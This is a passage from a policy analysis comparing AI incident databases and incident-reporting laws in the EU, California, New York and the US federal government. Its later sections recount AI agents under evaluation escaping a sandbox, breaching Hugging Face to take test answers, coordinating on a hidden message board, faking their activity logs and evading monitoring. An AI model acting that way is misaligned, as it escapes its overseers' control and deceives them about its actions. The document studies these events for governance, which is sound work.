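The OECD also wants people to report incidents directly, and Perset and colleagues designed a standard set of questions for these reports. They collected 88 possible criteria from the AIID, the monitor itself, the OECD's portal on product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of those sources and added 19 to fill gaps. The 29 criteria fall into eight groups, which the OECD calls dimensions. Seven of the criteria are mandatory.

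| Dimension | Criteria | Mandatory criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; information about the submitter; supporting material |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity; harm type |
| People and planet | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 4 | None |
| Data and input | 1 | None |
| AI model | 3 | None |
| Task and output | 2 | None |
| Other information | 3 | None |

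Perset and colleagues made most criteria optional to keep reporting simple, so a report can be complete without naming the AI system, the company behind it or the people it harmed. National authorities can require more. Making the system's name optional makes sense because a victim may not know it. The case for making the harmed party optional is weaker, since someone who reports a harm usually has at least a rough idea of who suffered it. The "affected stakeholders" criterion also appeared in at least three of the four sources.

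The mandatory question about the AI system's role offers six answers, and submitters can choose more than one:

- the system was the main cause of the incident
- it played a secondary part
- it missed a problem that it should have caught
- somebody relied on it too heavily or deliberately misused it
- a developer, operator or user made a mistake
- the system worked as intended but broke the law

The fourth answer covers very different kinds of conduct. Perset and colleagues' examples are a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool and someone who uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. Submitters can explain what happened in a text box, but a simple count of the answers would group the doctor's carelessness with deliberate surveillance.

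The monitor does not yet accept open submissions, and the OECD still describes the submission process as under development nearly two years after governments approved the framework in December 2024. The OECD also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. Until submissions open, it can use the framework's categories to label news stories, but it cannot test whether people outside the media can and will report incidents.

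### Trends measured as shares of coverage

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's media reports into 14 thematic clusters and follows each cluster's share of the coverage over time. The clusters include synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The main finding is that some clusters take up a growing share of coverage, some take up a shrinking share, and others attract attention intermittently.

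Shares help show what journalists and their readers are paying attention to. They also partly cancel out the general growth in AI news, which would otherwise make almost any theme appear to be rising. But shares must add up to 100%, so one theme's share can fall simply because another theme has grown. If privacy accounted for 100 of 500 reports one year and 150 of 1,000 the next, its share would fall from 20% to 15% while the number of privacy reports rose by half. A policymaker who took "declining" to mean that privacy harms were becoming less common would be mistaken.

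The same caution applies to the total. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page refers to an exponential increase in incidents. In *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk in Singapore, the monitor's developers reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI-related events was stable. By December the monitor's home page stated that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. All three statements can be true if AI news at first grew about as fast as incidents and more recently grew faster. But a boom in stories about AI investment would lower the share even if AI were causing just as much harm.

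### Harms outside the list or the press

One objection to the OECD's approach is that the monitor does not count a harm if it is missing from the agreed list or from the press that the software scans.

The objection is fairly weak when applied to the list. "Harm to communities" can cover a great deal, and the software applies it broadly. It listed a South Korean student's use of AI to cheat in exams as an incident that harmed the public interest. Harms are more likely to be hard to find in the list than missing from it. In December 2026 the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. The OECD monitor included the case but listed its only harm type as "other", so anyone who filtered for economic harm or harm to the public interest would have missed it.

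The objection is much stronger for the press. The monitor draws on outlets the OECD calls reputable, which Perset and colleagues say it identified by Alexa traffic rank, a measure of how many people visit a website. This may leave out a small trade journal or local newspaper that does careful work but has few visitors. Ranking outlets within each country makes the summaries more likely to include the press of smaller countries, but it cannot help people whose harm no journalist has covered.

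The OECD acknowledges on its incidents page that journalists and academics probably report only a small part of all AI incidents. It chose the international media as a starting point because many incidents never become public, and it presents the monitor as a "reality check" on whether the definition works in practice. It does not verify the articles or endorse the entries as its official view. The home page now calls the project a "media discourse monitor", which describes it more accurately than a worldwide count of harm.

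These caveats support using the monitor to test a definition and notice new kinds of harm, but not to compare how much harm AI does in different countries, because the missing incidents are unlikely to be a random sample. Green's false medical record could have reached the monitor because a national broadcaster reported it. A patient with the same false entry but no press coverage would have to wait until the monitor accepts open submissions. The form would let that patient identify themselves as an "affected stakeholder", but a report filed by the clinic or the software company could leave the patient out.

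## The AIAAIC Repository: classify harm from the side of the people affected

A patient who finds a false entry in her medical record can report it as an AI harm only if she knows who collects such reports and can find a category that fits. Most taxonomies are written for policymakers and engineers, so they would not help her much. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that this keeps the public uninformed. People often don't report harms, and they have little say in how others classify harms or regulate the systems behind them.

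The argument is strongest for harms that a developer would not regard as failures. A list of technical faults would leave out a deepfake app that works as designed, even though the woman in the fake video has lost control of her image. She can't count on the developer to report the harm, since disclosure invites lawsuits and bad publicity. Abercrombie and colleagues therefore work "outside-in", building categories from reports of what happened to people. They want journalists, campaigners, teachers and people filing complaints to be able to use these categories.

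### From reputational risk to public resource

Charlie Pownall, who co-wrote the paper, started the repository in June 2019. The OECD's catalogue page *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as originally a private, professional project to understand the reputational risks of AI. It has since become an open, public-interest resource, independent of government and industry.

This origin probably explains why the repository admits "controversies" as well as incidents. A company that worries about its reputation needs to know about a public row over a product even if the product has hurt nobody. Controversies also matter to the people affected, who may object to a system before it harms them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such case from the repository, in which more than 56,000 parents opposed South Korea's plan for AI-powered school textbooks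 and delayed it. The AIID's editors would probably treat the parents' campaign as general criticism, not an incident.

AIAAIC's definition of an incident suggests another reason. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes it as requiring a "sudden known or unknown event" that "becomes public" as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. A repository limited to such incidents would miss many gradual harms, such as job losses and the water consumption of data centres. It would also miss harms that never become public, however severe they are.

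Otherwise the repository's scope is broad. Sidhu and colleagues note that it includes events that could cause harm. It also covers algorithms and automation, so it can include cases like the kidney formula that CSET excluded as not being AI. People can base submissions on news stories, court filings or research reports. By 2024 the repository had more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more reports.

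### Nine harm types and 69 specific harms

By 2023 the repository had outgrown its categories, and generative AI was bringing new kinds of harm. That June a group of volunteers, eventually more than 25, began work on a new taxonomy. They surveyed about 50 of the repository's users, studied earlier taxonomies and human rights charters, and asked outside experts for comments. Between February and April 2024 they tested drafts on 39 incidents, making over 1,000 annotations and revising definitions where annotators disagreed. They took no money from companies or governments. Some work for one or the other, including a co-author at Volkswagen's machine-learning lab, but they took part in a personal capacity.

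The taxonomy defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties" from the use of an AI, algorithmic or automation system. "Third-parties" usually means people who never used the system, but here it must include users, because the categories include addiction and over-reliance, which mainly affect them. The term may mean anyone except the system's developer or operator, but this is uncertain because the financial category covers harm to any business, which could include either of them.

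The first version has nine harm types, which Abercrombie and colleagues divide into 69 specific harms.

| Harm type | What it covers | Specific harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of the ability or right to make decisions or to control one's identity or work | 4 | Impersonation; copyright loss |
| Physical | Injury to people or damage to physical property | 4 | Loss of life; property damage |
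| Psychological | Damage to the emotional and mental health of a person, organisation or society | 11 | Addiction; trauma |
| Reputational | Damage to the reputation of a person, group or organisation | 2 | Defamation; loss of trust |
| Financial and business | Financial damage to people, or strategic, operational, legal or financial damage to organisations | 7 | Livelihood loss; monopolisation |
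| Human rights and civil liberties | Use or misuse of technology that compromises basic rights and freedoms | 11 | Discrimination; privacy loss |
| Societal and cultural | Damage to the way societies, communities and economies function | 15 | Job losses; stereotyping |
| Political and economic | Manipulation of political beliefs, or damage to political institutions and government services | 7 | Electoral interference; power concentration |
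| Environmental | Direct or indirect damage to the environment | 8 | Carbon emissions; excessive water use |

The repository began as a study of reputational risk, but only two of the 69 specific harms fall under reputational harm. People disagree about whether reputational harm belongs alongside harm to people.

Annotators can record as many harms as they find in an incident, and they mark each as "actual" or "potential". A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it happened, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. For the false drug claim in Rebecca Green's medical record, an annotator might mark anxiety as actual and "personal health deterioration" as potential, because a doctor who believed the entry could treat her wrongly. AIAAIC's annotators often have to make this judgement from press reports, which CSET thought contained too little information to make it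 for intangible harms.

Abercrombie and colleagues compare their nine types of harm with eight other taxonomies. In their chart, neither the OECD nor CSET has a category for autonomy. The OECD's current list includes financial and environmental harm, though the chart, which cites a 2023 OECD paper, shows neither. The main advantage over the OECD's list is therefore more detailed categories. For example, someone whose voice a company has cloned can look up "personality rights loss" instead of guessing whether the case belongs under human rights or reputation.

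It is less clear how easily such a person could see the results. In 2024 AIAAIC reserved the data on impacts in its public spreadsheet for premium members, which fits poorly with a taxonomy meant for the public. At least some researchers have had access to harm labels since then. *AI Harmonics* (2025), which proposes a way to assess AI risks by the severity of harm, uses AIAAIC's labelled dataset. One reason for choosing it was that the OECD monitor relies on language models rather than experts to identify the people affected.

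### Looking for workers in the other two collections

If existing taxonomies overlook the people affected, those people should be hard to find in the records. Ledford (2025) tested this for workers in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* by searching the OECD monitor and the AIID on 1 August 2024.

The OECD monitor's "workers" filter for affected stakeholders returned 600 incidents in the United States since January 2023, with 6,744 news reports. The software had marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% across the whole monitor. The incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where they often concerned copyright or the use of a performer's likeness. Ledford suspects that the press overrepresents this sector because it covered the Hollywood strikes heavily. The "workers" label was also ambiguous, since it applied both to people whose jobs AI was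 changing and to engineers under pressure to build AI systems.

The AIID had no such filter, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and their 3,545 reports and searched the text for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing", "workplace" and "worker death". Ledford read the roughly 126 incidents this found and judged that only 57, or 8% of the database, involved workplace harms or risks to which AI had already contributed. All six incidents containing "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 containing "compensation" did, partly because that word also appears in stories about consumer settlements.

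Reading the reports was necessary because journalists frame the same event differently. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which ranked female applicants lower, is Incident 37 in the AIID. Some reports blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly described the technology as better than human judgment. Labour is often only a background theme in such stories, so an editor who relies on them may not think to record workers as the people harmed.

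The two totals don't show which collection covers workers better. The 600 incidents include predictions, which Ledford excluded from the 57, and the two searches covered different countries and periods. The AIID search would also have missed relevant incidents that used none of the seven terms. The OECD has since changed its labelling software, so the 35% may be out of date. Whatever the exact totals, a policymaker in 2024 would have had difficulty finding labour cases, because the AIID had no filter for them and the OECD monitor's filter mixed several different groups.

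Ledford did not examine AIAAIC, so the study gives evidence of a gap but does not test whether AIAAIC fills it. The 2024 taxonomy does name harms that a worker would recognise. It lists job losses and labour exploitation under "societal and cultural", and livelihood loss and the loss of a chance at employment under "financial and business", so a researcher would still have to combine specific harms from two types. Ledford also doubts that incident reports are enough to understand risks to workers, and suggests borrowing methods from epidemiology, auditing and social work. Even with a category for job loss, for instance, somebody has to decide whether a layoff is a harm or part of the normal working of an economy.

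### Who disclosed 202 privacy and ethics cases, and who was responsible

Hadan and colleagues used AIAAIC's records to study who discloses AI harms. In September 2024 they downloaded 622 reports about events from 2023 and 2024 and selected those labeled "privacy" or "ethical". They removed duplicates, added a few new reports, and excluded three that described no verified harm, risk or public concern, which left 202. Two researchers read the reports independently, line by line, and met every week to resolve disagreements. For each case they recorded the type of incident, its cause, who was responsible, who disclosed it and what followed, with more than one answer allowed in each category.

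| Who made the case public | Cases | Share of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and the general public | 76 | 38% |
| News media | 49 | 24% |
| Police, courts, regulators and other authorities | 46 | 23% |
| Researchers and fact-checkers | 22 | 11% |
| AI developers | 6 | 3% |
| Organisations that adopted the AI system | 4 | 2% |
| Platforms and other holders of large datasets | 3 | 1% |
| Whistleblowers and ethical hackers | 5 | 2% |
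| Not stated | 14 | 7% |

Developers, adopters and dataset holders together disclosed 13 cases, or 6%. (The paper's discussion gives a figure of less than 5%, which does not match the counts.) Hadan and colleagues held these organisations responsible much more often: developers and their partners in 67 cases (33%), and the companies and public bodies that adopted AI systems in 58 (29%). They held malicious users responsible in 51 cases (25%) and the algorithms in 14 (7%).

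The causes also support AIAAIC's case against starting from technical faults. Technical causes, such as errors and bias, contributed to 25 cases (12%), while organisational causes contributed to 117 (58%). The most common organisational cause was a company's failure to properly tell people how it would use their data or obtain their consent. The study also identified some victims whom a broad category would hide. Fake or non-consensual images, audio and video made up the largest type, with 78 cases. Seven of them also involved harassment, and all seven targeted children, with students sharing AI-generated nude images of classmates and school staff.

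The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. A sample of robotaxi crashes would presumably contain more technical causes. The disclosure figures may also understate what developers report, because reports made only to a regulator are not public. Hadan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only publicly disclosed cases and could not see what happened inside the organisations. They recommend a confidential reporting system like aviation's, or a legal duty to disclose.

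The labels were another source of error. Hadan and colleagues read 20 reports that had neither label and found that 12 met their definitions of a privacy or ethics incident. If that share held for the other unlabelled reports, the study missed about 250 relevant cases, more than it included. A sample of 20 is too small for a reliable estimate, but it suggests a large gap. They reply that the 12 cases showed the same patterns as the cases they included. This is a good reason to trust their list of incident types, but the missing cases could still change the percentages.

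### Scandal and injury in one list

A critic could still object that AIAAIC puts too many different things in one repository. Hadan and colleagues found concrete harm in 90 of the 202 cases (45%), while 111 (55%) led to public backlash, formal criticism or a loss of trust. They interpret this as a shift in the effects of AI, away from socioeconomic harm and towards consequences for the organisations responsible. The selection of cases is a simpler explanation, because AIAAIC admits controversies and the study's inclusion criteria required a formal investigation or significant public concern.

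The taxonomy itself is just as broad. Its "breach of ethics/values/norms" covers perceived violations as well as actual ones, so almost any scandal could qualify. "Increased competition" covers the unethical use of technology to gain market share. Both are specific harms, on the same level as loss of life, and the taxonomy has no severity scale, so a simple count of labels would give a dispute over business ethics the same weight as a death.

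Such a broad scheme may also be hard to apply consistently. A deepfake of an election candidate could be classed as impersonation, defamation, information degradation, political manipulation, electoral interference or all five. Hadan and colleagues attribute inconsistent terminology in the repository to its open contributions. An earlier test of its privacy label found a similar problem. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) reports that 11 of 69 randomly chosen cases without the label did involve privacy risks. At that rate, about 109 of the 685 unlabelled cases would have been relevant, compared with the 321 that the study analysed. Both tests concern the repository's older issue labels, so they suggest that the 2024 taxonomy could have similar problems but don't show that it does.

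Abercrombie and colleagues defend the overlaps as deliberate. For example, damage to one person's health and damage to public health are separate concepts, and a harmful product can cause both. They define every specific harm in writing, and their annotation software shows annotators these definitions and measures how much they agree. They expect agreement to improve as they revise the taxonomy but never to become perfect. They argue that a classification of harms from new technology needs flexibility more than stability, unlike a classification of plants and animals.

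This is a fairly good answer to the complaint about scandals. Someone who only wants injuries can select "bodily injury" and "loss of life" and ignore anything marked as potential. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the repository's records also list external harms separately from consequences and responses, so harm to people need not be confused with the reaction to it. But the filters depend on access to the labels and on sources that state clearly what happened.

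The answer on consistency is weaker, because changing a definition makes it harder to follow a harm over time. The number of cases may rise or fall with the wording unless somebody relabels the old records. Abercrombie and colleagues also acknowledged that, when they published the taxonomy, nobody outside the working group had tested it, so they did not know how well less experienced people could use it. The working group's trials therefore could not show that the public can use the taxonomy, which is its main claim. In a better trial, people like Green would classify what had happened to them, and researchers would compare their labels with those of trained annotators.

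## Legal reporting: oblige developers to tell authorities about the gravest events

Rebecca Green could see that her medical record was wrong, but she could not find out why the transcription tool had invented the entry or how many other patients were affected. The company behind such a tool may be able to learn both from its logs. Logs matter even more at the firms that build the most capable AI models, because these firms test new models privately before releasing them. If a model escapes from its test environment and nobody outside the firm notices, the event will not come to light through a victim's complaint or a news story.

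Legislators in the EU, California and New York have therefore made developers responsible for reporting. The reason, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, is that developers know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and may be reluctant to disclose serious failures. This fits the finding by Hadan and colleagues that developers rarely make cases public themselves. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleged that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that journalists could not have compiled from outside the company.

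Authorities can use such reports to look for new kinds of risk and check whether safeguards work. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes both uses, among others. Whether authorities receive a report depends on how each law defines the events that developers must report.

### The EU AI Act

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

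- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the way critical infrastructure is managed or operated
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's four classes of harm but sets a higher threshold, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance aims to follow the OECD wherever possible. The draft also narrows the rights clause. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, companies would have to report only significant, large-scale interference with rights, such as discriminatory recruitment software. A biased tool's rejection of a single applicant could therefore appear in the AIID without anyone having to report it to the authorities.

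Two separate duties rely on this definition. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some recruitment and credit-scoring tools. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) sets out the deadlines. The provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must tell the provider first, and then the authority.

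Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice sets limits of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the code.

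Only the duty on general-purpose models has practical effect so far. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2028 for the rest. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

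### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of incident:

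- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

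The deception clause does not apply during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. Researchers build tests to try to make a model deceive them, and without the exclusion every successful test might require a report.

San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* describes how lawmakers weakened the theft clause so that developers need to report hacking only when it causes physical harm. If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to report the theft to the state under this clause until somebody was hurt.

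New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses California's definition, as does a similar law in Illinois. An earlier version of the New York bill would have required developers to report hacking that only had the potential to cause serious harm. The final law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

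The table compares the triggers. The EU deadlines are those for high-risk systems.

| Law | Trigger | Must someone be killed or hurt? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Death or serious harm to health | Yes | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 |
| EU | Disruption of critical infrastructure | No | 2 days |
| EU | Breach of fundamental-rights law | No | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | No | 15 days |
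| California, New York | Access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights | Yes | 15 days; 72 hours |
| California, New York | Catastrophic harm | Yes, more than 50 people, unless damage exceeds $1 billion | 15 days; 72 hours |
| California, New York | Loss of control | Yes | 15 days; 72 hours |
| California, New York | Deception of the developer | No | 15 days; 72 hours |

The deception clause is the only one in the table that an event could meet without doing any harm.

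The public may learn little from these reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that developers report to the state, not to the public. The California Legislature's *SB 53* includes findings to justify limiting access to official records. Arnold and Llerena add that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. In Europe, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report in one case but would not say when, although the date determines whether the report met the "without undue delay" standard. Editors of a public repository therefore cannot count on these reports to fill gaps in press coverage.

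### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. Staff turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), two of the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never intended to release.

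The sandbox had one link to the outside, an internal server that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the server's software and used it to get out. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test.

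Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the victim's side. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's data processing, which let the intruders run their own code. They collected passwords and keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events. OpenAI later established that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, though nobody had told them to attack another company.

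The agents also worked together. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters recounts a conference talk in which OpenAI staff said that separate copies of the models had turned an internal software tool into a message board, where they shared ways of breaking out. OpenAI wiped the board, but a still-running model rebuilt it within two days. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the board, 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

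Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, detected the intrusion with security software that uses AI. The company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and also reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI admitted that its models were involved five days after the announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Accounts differ on when OpenAI knew. The company says its own security team discovered the unusual activity. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Küsters adds that the monitoring meant to catch such behaviour missed the agents' coordination, which came to light through an unrelated outage. Developers hold the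 logs, as the case for developer reporting says, but they can report an incident only if they notice it.

### Why California did not require a report

At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply.

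Arnold and Llerena analyzed that clause element by element in July. They thought it unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to solve the task. The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation is therefore too broad. The hardest element to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", since the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

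METR's finding about faked logs came out after both this analysis and the hearing. It makes deception easier to argue, but it does not establish whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, so Snow's conclusion may still be correct.

The clause is also somewhat circular. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report an event only if it already knows that the event involved deception and greater risk, although reporting is meant to help people find this out. Their objection is strong, because OpenAI and outside investigators needed weeks to reconstruct what the agents had done.

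State officials disagree about how well the law works. The emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. In August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself wanted a stronger law.

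Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California then sought the facts by subpoena, in an investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta began in September. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that it had answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected, and that every major laboratory faces the same problem.

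The independent report had limits that need not apply to a state investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

### What OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether it was required to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters thinks the breach probably fell outside the rules, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market,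 and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market.

The mix of models involved may explain some of this disagreement. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype, which supports Küsters's reading. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was already on the market, its provider arguably had a duty to report. A breach by unreleased models alone would be harder to bring under Article 55, even if it did the same damage.

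Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal questions about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

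The law also does not fully specify how much harm makes an incident "serious", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI filed an EU report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki without doing any measurable harm, but Euractiv reports that it filed none about another security incident, known as RubyGems.

### The US federal process

The US government began building a process for disclosing AI incidents in October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. At its first formal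 meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents.

Those agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the measures its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Actions caused mainly by an attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count. A "control near miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

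The Hugging Face breach would easily fit this definition, and so would an escape from a sandbox that harmed nobody. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The agencies have channels for reports of both incidents and near misses.

In early November Michael's process was still at the design stage, and the agencies' practices remained voluntary. There is no comprehensive federal AI law behind the task force's demand for immediate disclosure. For now, a company whose event falls below the state thresholds can compare it with a good federal definition, but it may face no penalty for not reporting it.

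Even a binding deadline would not help much if it started only when a company noticed the problem. Hoefer cites an Anthropic model that sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. The company detected the error in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, so a rule like California's, which gives developers 15 days from discovery, would barely have shortened it.

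### Investigation, publication and companies outside the frontier

GovAI argues that existing regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents, that independent people investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. It recommends that policymakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
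- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways of tracing agents to whoever is responsible for them
- specify what data developers must preserve
- try out "safe harbour" arrangements that encourage early and candid reports
- require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

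The Hugging Face case supports several of these. Including internal evaluations would settle the argument over unreleased models, and with better tracing, Hugging Face might have learned who was attacking it before OpenAI came forward. An independent investigator with legal powers could have asked about the safeguards that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine.

GovAI calls for sharing lessons across the industry, but not for publishing each report. Arnold and Llerena would let governments inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate, because outside experts had helped analyse the breach within days. Some details, such as an unpatched software flaw, would have to stay confidential for a time.

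Another complaint is that these laws cover the wrong companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, by Matias and Zhang (2026) of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, criticises the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the money and computing power used to train a model. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can control.

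They also want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain. The case for this is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the original developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers and does not hold the logs. But a wider duty would reach many small organisations with little ability to investigate. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, along with common standards for reports and for analysis after an incident. They also warn that some training methods reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, so even an honest company may file a wrong report.

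### The case for keeping thresholds high

Lawmakers had practical reasons for setting a high bar. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty would increase the burden on both the people who write reports and the people who read them. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the EU's enforcement unit at 36 people. If each of OpenAI's 80 or so reported losses of control took one investigator two weeks, that would take about three years of work, or a twelfth of the unit's annual capacity, for a single company. Many minor reports could also delay the response to a dangerous incident.

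Lawmakers may also have to accept a high threshold to get any law enacted. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the bill's sponsors narrowed it to address opposition, dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he had aimed for a meaningful law that the governor would sign. He later told Mission Local that the vetoed bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

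Workload is a good reason not to investigate every incident, but a weaker reason not to require a short notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice at first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the problem, or periodic reports for less urgent events. Officials could then investigate only the few cases that need it. The highest reporting thresholds also produce the least new information, because an accident that kills more than 50 people would be in the news anyway.

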